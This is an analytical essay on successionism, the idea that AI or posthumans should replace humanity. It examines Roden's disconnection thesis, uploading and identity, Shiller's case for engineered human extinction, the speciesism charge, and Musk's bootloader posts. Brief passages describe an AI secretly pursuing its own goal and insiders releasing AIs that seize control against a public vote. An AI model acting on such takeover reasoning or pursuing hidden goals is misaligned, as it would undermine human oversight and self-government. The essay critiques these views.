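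Caplan's test evaluates the person doing the imitating. Here we need to test the summary instead, by asking whether a successionist would accept a critic's summary of their view, and vice versa. This catches hasty readings. For example, Vox lists the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen among those who have come on board with e/acc, since he named its thinkers as "patron saints". But in a passage that Kulveit quotes from *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen writes that humans are and always will be "the masters of technology, not mastered by technology". Someone who wrote that would be unlikely to accept "AI should take over from humanity" as a summary of his view.

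Readers of Caplan's post pointed out that people with minority opinions have an advantage, because they learn the majority's views just by living among the majority. Successionists should therefore be better at impersonating their critics than the critics are at impersonating them, even if they are no more objective. The paraphrase test also depends on the speaker's honesty. Someone with an unpopular view can disown an accurate summary of it, and someone who benefits from being vague can reject every precise version without offering one.

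## David Roden's account of when successors stop being human

In arguing against the coexistence view, Torres assumes, as do most discussions of posthumans, that we can tell when a descendant of humans has stopped being human. This is easy for a woman with a pacemaker or a factory that builds copies of itself on the Moon. Harder cases include people with rebuilt brains, copies of people running on computers, and AI systems made out of human writing. For these, David Roden proposed a test in *Posthuman Life* (2014) based on whether a being can get along without the human world, rather than on how clever it is or what it is made of.

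### Three views that share a word

Transhumanists want to use technology to improve people. The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) explains this aim with a list from the philosopher David Pearce: super-longevity, super-intelligence and super well-being. They value much the same things as traditional humanists, such as reason and autonomy, and want more of them. For many transhumanists, a posthuman is what a person becomes if the project succeeds.

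Critical posthumanists, who are mostly literary scholars and philosophers, dispute the humanist belief that humans differ in kind from animals and machines. Herbrechter (2026), in *Eleven Takes on Critical Posthumanism*, explains that the "post" in the name applies to humanism, not to humans. Herbrechter regards the popular story, in which people turn into technology or AI supplants them, as transhumanism. So someone who calls themselves a posthumanist may have no opinion about whether AI will replace anyone. Some critical posthumanists say that we are already posthuman, meaning that an old picture of the self-sufficient individual no longer holds.

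Roden's view, speculative posthumanism, is that descendants of present-day humans could cease to be human through a history of technical alteration. *Deconstruction and Excision in Philosophical Posthumanism* (Roden, 2010) defends this view against an objection from the philosopher Andy Clark. People have always built tools into their thinking, as when they do long sums on paper, so Clark sees implants and smart gadgets as a continuation of that practice and concludes that we should stop believing in a posthuman future. Roden replies that if humans are the product of changing systems of bodies, tools and language, further changes could produce something else. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a posthuman future is impossible. Clark could still be right that most enhancements would leave people human, since every tool adopted so far has done so.

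### The disconnection thesis

In *The Disconnection Thesis*, Roden (2013) distinguishes two senses of "human". In the narrow sense, a human is a member of *Homo sapiens*. The wide sense covers the "Wide Human", the whole system that people form with their languages, cities, laws, machines and livestock. A thing belongs to this system if it depends on the system to keep functioning and contributes something in return. Toothbrushes and mobile phones are therefore human in the wide sense, while people are human in both. One reason to count inventions as human in this sense is that they helped to make people what they are. Dairy farming, for example, favoured genes that let adults digest milk.

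Descent is wide too, and Roden defines it in two steps:

- Anything that a part of the Wide Human brings about through a technically mediated process is a wide human descendant.
- Anything that a wide human descendant brings about through such a process is also one.

A genetically altered child is a wide descendant of humans, and so is an AI designed by another AI that human engineers designed. Under the disconnection thesis, such a descendant is posthuman if and only if it has ceased to belong to the Wide Human as a result of technical alteration, or is a wide descendant of a being that has. The second condition covers later generations, which could not leave the Wide Human because they never belonged to it.

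Without the words "as a result of technical alteration", a pet pig that ran off into the woods would count as posthuman. *Disconnection at the Limit* (Roden 2018) also restricts the thesis to agents, so that ruins and discarded phones don't count. An agent is roughly a system that maintains itself and can exploit its surroundings to survive, and it need not be rational or moral. The book's reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews complains that Roden could have said more about the difference between agency and moral agency, since a posthuman might be a formidable agent that nobody could hold responsible for anything.

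Roden avoids defining posthumans as beings that have lost an essential human feature, because nobody knows what the essential features are, if there are any. The philosopher Nicholas Agar has suggested a biological test, which counts beings as posthuman if they no longer interbreed with ordinary people. Roden objects that laboratories can already move genes between species, and that the test doesn't apply to things that don't reproduce sexually, including every AI.

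### Four cases

Suppose Ana, an accountant, has her brain scanned, and a copy of her mind keeps doing accounts on a rented server. The copy does not belong to *Homo sapiens*, but it isn't posthuman either, because it needs electricity, technicians and clients. If it later acquired robots and solar panels and could repair both without human help, it could become posthuman with no change in its memories or personality.

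Whether a heavily enhanced person is still human depends on the definition. Someone who is 300 years old and can outthink anyone now alive is posthuman on Nick Bostrom's definition, which requires only one central capacity far beyond what current humans can reach without new technology. On the disconnection thesis, she is still human as long as she shops, votes and sees a doctor. A change that made ordinary society impossible for her could take her out of the human system. Roden imagines people who think together in a shared medium without language and no longer have beliefs that a sentence could express. They might have lost one human ability and gained another that we have no word for, so he writes of "alteration" rather than "enhancement".

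An AI that learned from human text and answers customers' questions for a company is a wide descendant of humans and a working part of the human system. Roden remarked in 2013 that people had to build, maintain and power the AI of the time, and this is still true of today's far more capable systems. His 2018 paper puts more weight on whether a being could acquire purposes that humans did not set. An AI that secretly pursued a goal of its own on the company's servers would have such a purpose but would still depend on the human system. The earlier emphasis on independence is better, because otherwise any disobedient program would be well on the way to being posthuman.

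A self-sustaining AI economy, with its own mines, chip factories and power stations, is the clearest case of independence. It probably also counts as an agent in the minimal sense, since it maintains itself. Roden takes an example from Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando*, where software agents trade too fast for any conscious person to keep up and convert inhabited planets into something more productive. But an economy could run without people and still be under their control. Under a literal reading of the definition, it would have left the Wide Human even if a parliament could switch it off.

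In the gradual scenario of Kulveit and colleagues, people who lived off the economy and contributed nothing would also fail the definition's condition for belonging to the human system. They wouldn't be posthuman, because nothing had altered them, but it would be as accurate to say that the humans had left the system as that the machines had.

Disconnection is therefore a poor guide to displacement. A self-sufficient machine colony near Neptune might be posthuman without harming anyone. A dictator's robot police could end human self-government while still depending on human mechanics for maintenance.

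### Judging posthumans in advance

Roden's thesis is only that posthumans are possible. This is weaker even than the mild claim, which is a forecast. Someone could accept Roden's thesis and still campaign to ban every technology that might lead to posthumans. Roden calls it an egregious mistake to confuse his view with transhumanism, because transhumanists think enhancement is a good idea.

Roden also admits that his thesis gives no criteria for telling when a disconnection has happened. Independence comes in degrees, so it is unclear whether a machine colony that imports one kind of chip from Earth every ten years has disconnected. This vagueness is tolerable in a philosophical account, since nobody can identify the first *Homo sapiens* either, but it means a government could not use disconnection as a legal threshold. The measures of displacement are more practical for that purpose, because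 people can at least try to take a function back from AI and see what happens.

Roden builds a more controversial practical argument on the thesis. He argues that people whose technology might produce posthumans have a duty to consider how that would turn out, but that posthumans might be so unlike us that nobody could evaluate their lives beforehand. He calls this the posthuman impasse. He thinks posthumans might eventually be understood, because some beings might be able to think in both human and posthuman ways and act as interpreters. But he expects the morally important features of posthumans to emerge only as the process that produces them unfolds. Nineteenth-century forecasters could not have foreseen the computer industry from the logic of Boole and Frege, and he sees no reason to think we would do better. He concludes that our interest in evaluating posthumans gives us an interest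 in making or becoming them.

This conclusion is too quick. Wanting to find out what something would be like can be a very weak reason to bring it about, particularly if it can't be undone. Nobody can know the full effects of a nuclear war in advance either, and that is no reason to start one. Roden recognises that some disconnections could be terrible for humans, and considers whether precaution should rule them out. A rule strict enough to ban every technology with uncertain long-term effects would also ban nearly everything else, including giving up technology. A milder rule would require some evidence of harm, but he thinks such evidence will appear only when a disconnection is close, so people have to get close to find it. At most, this justifies approaching a disconnection, not going through with one. Even that may be hard to do deliberately because, as a reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical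 Reviews points out, we might not notice that a disconnection was happening until it was over.

Waiting to judge posthuman life also changes who judges it. If the evaluators have become posthuman themselves, their approval may be a product of the alteration. Roden recognizes this problem and accepts that no fixed group of participants can settle whether to become posthuman. But people can judge some consequences while they are still human. Farmers, for example, can object to losing their land without knowing what a posthuman's experiences are like.

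Roden writes that we cannot assume a posthuman world without humans would be worse than a human world without posthumans. In the four-outcome comparison, this leaves "successors only" without a score rather than giving it a high one, though critics could easily misread the remark as successionism.

### Whether an upload is the same person

None of this settles whether Ana survived her scan. That depends largely on what a person is, as Sauchelli shows in *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*. Animalists hold that each of us is a human organism, so they would say Ana stayed on the scanning table, however good the copy. On the psychological approach, each of us is a mind, which continues as long as enough of its memories, intentions and character do. Ana may then have moved to the server, if a computer can have the right mental states.

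Olson, in *The Central Dogma of Transhumanism*, argues that Ana can't have moved. Suppose the technicians load the scan onto two servers. Both copies have an equal claim to be Ana, but one person can't be two. The usual reply is that she survives only if there is exactly one continuation. But then her survival depends on what happens on a second machine that has no contact with the first. Worse, a painless scan that left her brain intact would end her existence, because there would be two continuations, the copy and the woman on the table.

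In another of Olson's puzzles, a British society wants to make a replica of Wittgenstein from an old brain scan so that it can question the replica without distressing the man. An Austrian society wants to bring back Wittgenstein himself. They would have to do exactly the same thing, so uploading seems to abolish the difference between a person and a copy. Olson thinks both puzzles arise because people are material things, and a material thing can't go anywhere unless some of its matter goes too.

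Some transhumanists answer that a person is a pattern of information. Olson replies that a pattern, like a number, can't change or think, and people do both. Gradual replacement is a better answer. If a computer took over Ana's brain one small piece at a time, she would never lose all her matter at once, and Olson accepts that the puzzle about copies would not arise. He doubts that anyone will think the gradual method works but the sudden one doesn't. That view isn't absurd, though, since a ship can survive having its planks replaced over twenty years but not being burnt and rebuilt from the drawings.

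Weir (2024), in *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism*, argues that the reason for wanting to upload and the reason for believing it possible rest on opposite views of identity. People want to upload so that they themselves will be there in the future, which makes sense if identity is a deep, all-or-nothing fact. But the usual reason for thinking an upload would be you is that identity is only psychological or physical continuity. Derek Parfit argued that if so, identity doesn't matter in the way we suppose, since having two good copies can hardly be as bad as death when having one is as good as survival.

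The philosopher Ernest Sosa replies that someone who loves cubes and learns that cubes are six-sided solids with square faces should start valuing such solids, not stop valuing cubes. Weir counters that someone who prized amethyst for a magical power to prevent drunkenness could reasonably lose interest on learning that it is ordinary violet quartz. Which comparison fits depends on whether our concern for survival rests on a mistaken belief in something like a soul. I doubt that it does for everyone, since plenty of people who believe in no such thing still look after their future health. Weir's dilemma also applies to ordinary survival. If continuity is all there is, waking up tomorrow is no deeper a form of survival than a successful upload. Olson (2022), in *The Metaphysics of Transhumanism*, asks whether uploading might be just as good for us even if it isn't survival.

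Whether humans survive in a world of emulations depends on the same choice. Suppose everyone on Earth uploads by a method that destroys the brain. On the psychological approach, all eight billion people could survive as emulations, whereas on animalism they all die and leave behind machines with their memories.

Sauchelli comes close to Finneron-Burns's conclusion about AIs that nobody copied from a person. If we are minds, and a computer can have the mental states that matter, such AIs might count as some of us. But Sauchelli is not convinced that digital consciousness of the relevant kind is possible, and so doubts that current systems qualify. Besides, a theory of what makes me the same person tomorrow doesn't determine who belongs to "us". If having the right kind of mind were enough, intelligent Martians would belong too, and few people would count their survival as ours.

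### Whether coexistence would last

Torres expects people in Silicon Valley to quarrel in public over whether humanity's successors should be transformed humans or AIs built from scratch. Torres gives Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as one example of someone who favours transformed humans. Altman has argued that people must merge with machines to survive, and he signed up with a company called Nectome in the hope of having his brain digitised after death.

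Uploading weakens this division. If Olson is right, an upload is a newly built being with somebody else's memories. On Roden's account, even an AI built from scratch is a descendant of humans. The division still helps describe what people hope for, because someone who wants to be among the successors has a different motive from someone who is content to be replaced by strangers.

Torres thinks the difference matters little to everyone else, because posthumans of either kind would find ordinary humans useless and a burden. This would end coexistence only if posthumans ran the world and would not tolerate such dependants for long.

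If posthumans are as capable as their advocates hope, posthuman rule is plausible but not certain. Roden allows that disconnection could be slow and partial, with some beings able to live in both human and posthuman societies. In that case there might be no single class of posthumans to take charge.

Humans would use resources, but perhaps only a tiny share of what posthumans could collect. Torres describes the hoped-for posthumans as living in simulations powered by Dyson swarms, vast arrays of collectors around a star. Earth intercepts less than one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so a civilisation that could capture the rest would gain almost nothing by taking ours. Still, even a tiny gain is enough reason to remove something one doesn't value at all, and the early posthumans would have to start with the nearest resources.

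So the argument depends mostly on whether posthumans would care about humans even slightly. AIs built from scratch might not. Transformed humans, though, would begin with human parents and friends, and some would have unenhanced children. The argument is therefore weakest for transformed humans, the group that Torres most wants to add to the charge of favouring extinction. But their affection for humans might fade over generations, or an alteration might remove it. Torres also quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wondering whether humans are "kind of too sad in some ways" to keep around, so posthumans might phase humans out for what they took to be ethical reasons. If Roden is right that we can't predict posthumans' values, Torres has no grounds for calling the outcome obvious, and others have no grounds for promising that humans and posthumans will live side by side.

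A reader replying to Kulveit in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform* distinguishes AIs seizing power by force from humans willingly transferring it through legal and economic processes, and thinks a willing transfer would probably be good or at least neutral. People might keep their property and rights after such a transfer, but the new rulers could later change the law, so this reply also depends on their goodwill.

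A more cautious version of Torres's argument would drop the prediction that humans would last only briefly. Suppose coexistence had a 0.1% chance of ending each year. It would have about a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years and almost none of lasting ten thousand. To last indefinitely, it would need the yearly risk to keep falling. The same arithmetic applies to humans living without posthumans, who would still face pandemics, wars and asteroids, so coexistence is riskier only if posthumans would add more danger than they removed.

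## Derek Shiller's argument that humans should be replaced

In *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, published in *Bioethics* in 2017, the philosopher Derek Shiller argues that once people can design artificial creatures that live significantly better lives than humans and use resources more efficiently, "we should engineer the extinction of the human race" and give the resources to these creatures. He argues that it would be better for humans to make way even if the two could live side by side forever.

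This is one of the plainest statements of the strong claim. Shiller wants people to end the human species deliberately, but without force or suicide. They would have artificial children instead of natural ones, either switching all at once or having fewer natural children over several generations. The last humans would grow old in the company of their creations.

Shiller leaves only the strength of "should" vague, and he acknowledges this. He says replacement would be "the good and decent thing for us to do as a species", but that people who declined might be doing nothing wrong, and that a right to reproduce may entitle them to decline. So he holds that replacement would be better than carrying on and that people have a strong moral reason to bring it about, but not that they must.

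### From better lives to extinction

Shiller assumes that people will be able to build minds that match natural ones in every respect that matters morally, so that artificial creatures can be conscious, fall in love and write novels. He also assumes that it will be fairly easy to leave out humanity's faults. Evolution favoured traits that helped our ancestors survive, whether or not they made anyone happy, which is why people get stiff joints, want things they can't have and are cruel to each other. A designer would not need to copy these faults. This second assumption looks less safe than it did in 2017, because developers now train AI largely on human writing, which includes examples of human cruelty.

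Shiller's moral premise, which he calls the Future Beneficence Principle, is that we ought to make a fairly small sacrifice if it would make the lives of later generations much better, even if it changes which people will be born. He supports it with a related principle that most people already accept, that we shouldn't take a small gain for ourselves if it does far more harm to future generations. For example, heating the planet for profit seems wrong even though the people who suffer from the heat wouldn't have been born under a different energy policy, because different couples would have met.

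Shiller then finds no reason to accept the duty not to harm while rejecting the duty to benefit. If every large policy changes who is born, no particular future person ends up better or worse off because of it. We only choose between a population that lives well and one that lives less well, so "don't choose the worse" means the same as "choose the better". Most policies with long-run effects also do some harm. If future benefits didn't count, they could never outweigh that harm, and we could hardly do anything.

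From there the argument is short:

1. Land, energy and effort are finite, and whatever supports humans could support artificial creatures instead.
2. The artificial creatures would live much better lives and need less to live on.
3. Giving them the resources would therefore greatly improve the well-being of future generations.
4. It would cost people now alive comparatively little.
5. So people should let the human line end.

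Shiller compares this with the philosopher Julian Savulescu's principle that parents should choose the child they expect to have the best life. If the principle is right, he sees no reason to exempt children made of silicon. In a footnote, he says it is about as plausible that we should also replace all animal life on Earth, because wild animals suffer so much. His main argument rests on how good the replacements' lives would be, whereas arguments for extinction more often begin with suffering. Qureshi and Wiblin discuss two such arguments with the philosopher Andreas Mogensen, one based on animal welfare and the other on the view that reducing suffering matters most. Mogensen still thinks extinction would be very bad.

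### Whether anyone benefits

Because people who never exist don't miss anything, many philosophers accept a *procreation asymmetry*: the misery a child would suffer is a reason not to have it, but the happiness it would enjoy is no reason to have it. If they are right, we deprive no one by not building a silicon utopia.

The asymmetry does less damage to Shiller's argument than it seems to. Taken alone, it would also excuse the polluter, since the people of 2300 could hardly complain about a policy without which they would never have been born. To condemn the polluter, a believer in the asymmetry needs a further principle, such as that if someone will be living here in 2300 anyway, it should be someone who lives well. Shiller can use that principle too, but he can no longer appeal to numbers. If a field could support ten artificial minds in place of one farmer, the extra nine would not strengthen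 his case. It would matter only that each of the ten lived better than the farmer.

A more thorough objection is that only the preferences of people who already exist count. A commenter on *Thought experiment if human extinction improves the world* argues this and concludes that there is nothing wrong with preferring human descendants to AIs. This objection blocks Shiller's argument, but it also implies that the people of 2300 matter only as far as people today happen to care about them, which gives them little protection against the polluter.

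### What the last humans would give up

Premise 4 is an estimate of how much harm extinction would do, and Shiller says little to support it except that the last generation need not be lonely or in despair. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler has argued that people depend on others living after them more than they realise. He thinks much of what we do would seem pointless if we learned that nobody would ever be born again, even if we lived out our own lives in comfort. If he is right, a painless extinction could still do great harm to the last generation.

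Danaher, in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, calls these later lives the "collective afterlife" and argues that artificial offspring could make our own lives more meaningful by providing one. That works for some projects, such as a mathematician's proof that machines could finish. But an oncologist's results would be useless to beings without cells, and a grandmother who wants her family to go on probably wants human descendants. Shiller doesn't estimate how many people have projects that depend on humans surviving.

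Extinction also conflicts with free choice. Suppose 99% of people take Shiller's advice, but the other 1%, about 83 million people, have three children per couple, and their descendants do the same. Their numbers would grow by half each generation, so after 12 generations, or about 360 years, there would be more humans than there are now. For extinction to happen, either nearly everyone must agree, and keep agreeing, or someone must stop the rest from having children. Shiller rejects force, so in practice he is recommending extinction to each couple without any means of bringing it about.

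### Comparing lives across kinds of mind

We can call the successors' lives "significantly better" only if we can compare them with ours on a single scale. That comparison is easy if the successors are much like us. For example, a life with the same friendships but no arthritis is better than one with arthritis.

Shiller agrees that some obstacles are good for us, but argues that designers could give our artificial successors as many as are useful, including gambling problems and a tendency to fail at romance. Evolution is very unlikely to have already given humans the ideal amount of misery. This is a good reply to the objection that hardship gives human life its depth, and people's behaviour supports it, since parents don't teach their children to mismanage money to make them value solvency more later.

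Shiller's reply about diversity causes more trouble. To those who would keep humans for the sake of variety, he says that artificial creatures could vary far more than humans do. No doubt they could, but the stranger the successors are, the less sure we can be that their lives are better than ours. It is hard to say, for example, whether a mind that splits into forty copies every morning and merges them at night has a better life than a human, and Roden would doubt that we could judge this at all beforehand. Shiller's argument needs successors familiar enough for us to judge that their lives are better, but strange enough to vary more than humans do.

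Shiller also assumes machine consciousness, and gives a brief reason to expect it in a footnote. If artificial neurons can do what natural ones do, a machine could behave as we do through similar processes, and we credit other animals with experiences for roughly the same reason. He accepts that it is very reasonable to doubt whether we could ever know if a machine was conscious.

That doubt matters more than Shiller allows. Suppose an acre yields 60 units of well-being if humans use it, 900 if conscious machines do, and none if the machines turn out to be unconscious. Anyone who maximises expected well-being will prefer the machines once the chance that they are conscious exceeds 60/900, or about 7%. Just above that threshold, they would end humanity for the sake of machines that were about 93% likely to feel nothing. Shiller isn't committed to this, because his thesis applies only once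 people can actually make conscious machines. But anyone acting on his thesis would have to decide how sure they need to be that the machines are conscious, and the paper offers no guidance on that.

### Replacement or coexistence

Shiller doubts that improving humans would work as well as replacing them, because nobody designed the human body to be easy to repair, and genes and upbringing affect people in ways too tangled to fix one at a time. Even perfected humans would need farms, houses and a good deal of space, so the case against coexistence is mainly about resources.

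That argument supports giving humans less, but it weakens as their share shrinks. If humans keep 0.01% of the Earth's land, slightly more than the area of Northern Ireland, then on the same invented figures total well-being is less than 0.01% lower than under complete replacement. Almost anything could outweigh a loss that small, such as existing people's strong wish that humanity should survive, or the chance that the machines are unconscious.

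Shiller's premises support a drastic reduction in the number of humans, but not outright extinction. He partly concedes this when he says it would be consistent with the spirit of the proposal to keep "a token number of human beings" in small communities for diversity's sake. In the four-outcome comparison, that makes a world of successors and a few humans about as good as a world of successors only, and both far better than a world of humans alone. To justify extinction, he would have to show that even a few humans do more harm than good, for instance because they would multiply again or threaten the successors, and he doesn't try to show this.

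### Successors as insurance

Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, want artificial successors for nearly the opposite reason. They hold that humans collectively have absolute intrinsic value and that their extinction would be a loss to the universe, perhaps the end of all value in it if there is no life elsewhere. But they suggest that humanoid robots should carry on what they can if extinction becomes unavoidable, as it might some day through runaway climate change or an incurable virus.

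Lavazza and Vilaça take their model from Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, in which a mother has a robot study her sick daughter so it can take the girl's place if she dies. In their scenario, robots would learn particular people's voices, tastes and memories in the same way. There would not be enough robots for everybody, so someone would have to decide whom to copy, and whether to leave out criminals or the old. Lavazza and Vilaça doubt that voting could settle this. They would give the choice to a machine-learning system trained to pick the traits that would help the new society flourish, though people might first vote to rely on it. But someone would have to tell the system what counts as flourishing, so the disagreement would only move to that earlier decision.

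The robots would probably not be conscious, but Lavazza and Vilaça think they would still preserve part of what matters, because they could behave morally, add to knowledge, and perhaps restart life from chemicals or steer evolution back towards beings that feel.

Alexandre Erler's commentary *AI Successors Worth Creating?* (2024) describes the proposal as an insurance policy and doubts that it would provide the intended benefit. He asks how many of us would want extra years of life as a sleepwalker, even one who wrote brilliant books that no conscious being would ever read. On some theories, unconscious copies might be psychologically continuous with us without their existence being worth much to anybody. He finds the proposal stronger if the successors are conscious, and prefers a "benign" extinction in which the species disappeared but its members lived on as posthumans. Erler's objection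 seems right about the robots' art and science. It doesn't apply to the hope of restarting conscious life, but that hope is unlikely to be fulfilled, and a store of frozen cells and some durable machinery might serve the purpose as well as a society of robots.

Erler also thinks the effort might be better spent on preventing extinction. Lavazza and Vilaça had suggested that a network of successors might hold off a hostile superintelligence, but Erler points out that anyone who could build such a network could presumably use it to save the humans. Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) reply in *That's Why is Worth Continuing to Think About Our Successors* that they don't want to hasten extinction, and that preventing it is compatible with creating successors as insurance. The two are compatible, but both would need engineers and computers, and Lavazza and Vilaça don't say how to divide them.

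Unlike Shiller, Lavazza and Vilaça think a future with humans would be best, and they prefer AI successors only to a future with neither. A headline describing all three as philosophers who want AI to replace humanity would be wrong about Lavazza and Vilaça.

### The charge of speciesism

Shiller expects readers to resist his argument out of attachment to their own species, which he likens to bias in favour of one's own sex or race. This kind of species bias is usually called *speciesism*, a term that Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* (1975) made widely known. *Science and Speciesism* quotes the book's definition, which is roughly a bias for the interests of one's own species and against those of others.

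The most famous use of the term "speciesist" in connection with AI was as an insult, which Larry Page, then head of Google, directed at Elon Musk. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) places their argument at Musk's 44th birthday party in July 2015. In that account, Page expected humans to merge with machines and many kinds of intelligence to compete until the best won. Musk said that the machines would destroy humanity, and Page called him a "specieist". Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk puts the argument at a party in 2013, according to Fox Business' *'I f----ing like humanity, dude'*. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* also relays the physicist Max Tegmark's account, in his book *Life 3.0*, of Page arguing that it would be wrong to restrain digital minds and that people should "let the best minds win".

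The harshest version came from Musk, who testified under oath in April 2026 in his lawsuit against OpenAI. Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections* reports that he said he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page answered "that would be fine so long as artificial intelligence survives". Musk had a reason to tell it this way. Roytburg's (2026) *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* reports that he told the jury OpenAI exists because of Page's insult, and that he was seeking more than $150 billion in damages over what OpenAI had since become. The testimony may still be true, but it is one man's memory of a conversation more than ten years earlier.

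The versions commit Page to different things. If he said that extinction would be fine, he made the strong claim that replacement is acceptable. If he only called Musk a speciesist, he denied that belonging to a species is what makes someone matter. Someone can believe that and still be horrified by the thought of eight billion deaths, just as someone who thinks race has no moral importance doesn't want any race to disappear. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) explains the insult as caring more about humans than about "a potentially sentient AI". The word "potentially" matters because a being that doesn't exist yet has no interests for anyone to be biased against, so the charge has more force once there are AIs that can feel.

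Bernard Williams, in "The Human Prejudice", rejects the comparison with racism. A racist who has to justify himself usually makes up something about intelligence or character, because "he's white" won't do as a reason. But people openly give "she's a human being" as a reason every day, and it needs no further justification. Williams denies that there is any cosmic point of view from which humans matter more or less than other things. He imagines wise and fair-minded aliens who conclude that the world would be better without us, and thinks it would be proper to ask a human who agreed to help them, "Which side are you on?"

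Jaquet, a critic of speciesism, lists the essay among the defences of it. As an answer to Shiller it has a gap, because Williams's aliens come for people who are already alive, while Shiller would let everyone die of old age. Loyalty to the living doesn't obviously include a duty to see that they have human great-grandchildren. (People also say "which side are you on?" to soldiers who refuse to fight in an unjust war.)

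In *Why I am not a successionist*, Nina Panickssery agrees that it would be hard to justify a definition of value that required biological humans. She objects to replacing humans because she prefers her own kind, as she prefers her relatives to strangers with similar traits. She wouldn't sterilise or kill her family so that smarter, kinder and happier people could take their place. She could accept gradual change, like the evolution of chimp-like ancestors into humans, if each generation came from the last and endorsed the next. She contrasts this with a scenario in which the chimps raise llamas for meat, and the llamas become wise and good, peacefully sterilise the chimps and take over.

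Panickssery's argument is weakest where she says that biology hardwired this preference in her. A reader replied that biology had also given him a wish to hurt people who oppose him, and that he works hard to suppress it. That objection is fair, and she would do better to say that most people, on reflection, approve of loving their families and disapprove of revenge. Her position requires only that people may each prefer their own family, which most of us believe.

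Family feeling has limits. I may feed my own children first, but I may not take food from the neighbours' children to do it. Welsh speakers can want Welsh to be spoken in 2300 without thinking it the best language, and we start to object only when such a group mistreats people who are already there. So Panickssery's preference is a good reason not to build replacements, but a poor justification for mistreating conscious machines that already exist. It also gives no reason to people who don't share it. She accepts that if extinction were nearly inevitable, it would be worth trying to build a worthy successor, whatever would make one worthy, and Lavazza and Vilaça agree.

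### Hendrycks on utilitarians at AI companies

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thinks arguments like Shiller's are tied to dangerous ideas. His essay *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, 9 September 2026) is about total utilitarianism, the view that the right act is whichever produces the largest sum of pleasure minus suffering, no matter who feels it. Philosophers have long objected that this view would require everyone to give their resources to a "utility monster", an imaginary creature that gets far more pleasure from them than anyone else does. Hendrycks argues that AIs could become real utility monsters, because they might get more pleasure per watt than humans do and there could be vastly more of them.

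Hendrycks cites Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, who renamed the utility monster a "super-beneficiary" and described a compromise in which such beings get 99.99% of resources and humans get 0.01%. He calls the human share a terrarium, though it would be a large one, because 0.01% of the Sun's output is over 200,000 times all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. His better point is that someone who wants humans to have a small share out of generosity, but thinks nearly all the value lies elsewhere, will give up that share if the compromise falls through and they have to choose.

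Hendrycks describes a scenario in which that choice might arise. The public votes to limit AI's power and keep humans in charge, but utilitarians at an AI company think the vote locks in a worse future. They release AIs that can take control, accepting some risk of human extinction. He calls this an insider threat and wants the US government to block utilitarian influence within AI companies once machines can do more of the research. His evidence that such people are numerous is thin. He relies on Andrew Critch's estimate that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because AI would be morally superior, and on friendships, marriages and a shared house that connect senior staff with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. Such ties are weak evidence of what someone would do with a superintelligence. Hendrycks acknowledges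 that perhaps none of the people he names would endorse extinction.

*The standard case for delaying AI* argues that effective altruists' usual reasons for slowing AI down rest on an unstated preference for the human species, and that impartial concern for well-being doesn't support those reasons. If many effective altruists do have this preference, they are less willing to accept humanity's replacement than Hendrycks fears.

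A utilitarian can answer him on the theory too. A principle can be right even if most people hate one of its conclusions, since impartiality also required slave owners to free their slaves. Utilitarians also have strong reasons for caution, because an AI that pursued some arbitrary goal might fill the galaxy with machinery and no happiness. If a happy machine civilisation could last a billion years, spending a thousand years making sure that its members were conscious and well would give up a millionth of the total happiness, whereas a 1% chance of getting it wrong would give up a hundredth in expectation. The employee who overrides the vote is therefore making a mistake by utilitarian standards.

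This answer works as long as we can wait. If we couldn't, and the machines were almost certainly happy, a total utilitarian would have to choose them over us, and Hendrycks is right that most people would be appalled. His alternative, Eigenism, weights our concern for others by how closely we are connected to them. That would protect humanity from being replaced by unfamiliar AIs, but it might protect us less well from a companion AI that someone talks to all day and feels closer to than to strangers in another country.

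Rejecting utilitarianism doesn't refute Shiller's argument, because he never relies on adding up pleasures and declines to say why we have duties to future generations. He suggests that readers who can't accept his conclusion treat the paper as a *reductio*, a proof that one of its assumptions must be false, and choose which one to give up. He warns that those who give up the assumption that machines can be conscious are in a precarious position, because they might have to reconsider when somebody finds out how minds work.

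## Elon Musk's "biological bootloader" posts and how ambiguity works

Shiller set out the strong claim plainly and at length, so his critics can argue about whether he is right, but people reading Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, first have to argue about what he meant. On 3 August 2014 he wrote on Twitter: "Hope we're not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence." He added that this was, unfortunately, more and more probable. On 4 October 2026 he used the phrase again on the same site, which he had since bought and renamed X: "Propagating super intelligence to the stars is a great success condition for a biological ..."

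In 2014 Musk hoped that humanity was not just a bootloader, and in 2026 he described how a bootloader could succeed. Many readers concluded that he now wants machines to replace humanity, but his posts can be read in other ways.

### What the metaphor implies

A bootloader is a small program that runs when a computer starts. *The Silicon Man*, Ginevra Davis's 2026 essay in Arena Magazine on Musk's use of the phrase "biological bootloader", explains that a bootloader prepares the machine, loads the operating system and then goes idle. In the metaphor, people are the bootloader, and superintelligence, software that beats people at every mental task, is the operating system. Davis takes the metaphor to imply that humans exist to start the machines, and that their last job is to sit back and watch.

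Davis notes that the bootloader isn't necessarily deleted. An ordinary computer keeps it for the next restart. So the metaphor fits both a future in which people survive and one in which they don't. It fits badly with a future in which people stay in charge, because a bootloader doesn't control the computer after startup.

"Success condition" is also a programming term for the test of whether a piece of code has done its job. A bootloader has done its job once the operating system is running. Read literally, then, most of Musk's sentence is close to a definition, to which he added "to the stars" and "great".

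In April 2025, between the two posts, Musk wrote that "it increasingly appears that humanity is a biological bootloader for digital superintelligence". The post repeats his 2014 forecast without the words "hope" and "unfortunately". Arena Magazine's essay interprets it as written by someone who had tried for a decade to secure a human future and finally gave up, though with some awe at what was coming. But a flat forecast isn't enough to show that he felt this way, since people also stop saying "unfortunately" about things they have got used to.

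### Four readings of the October post

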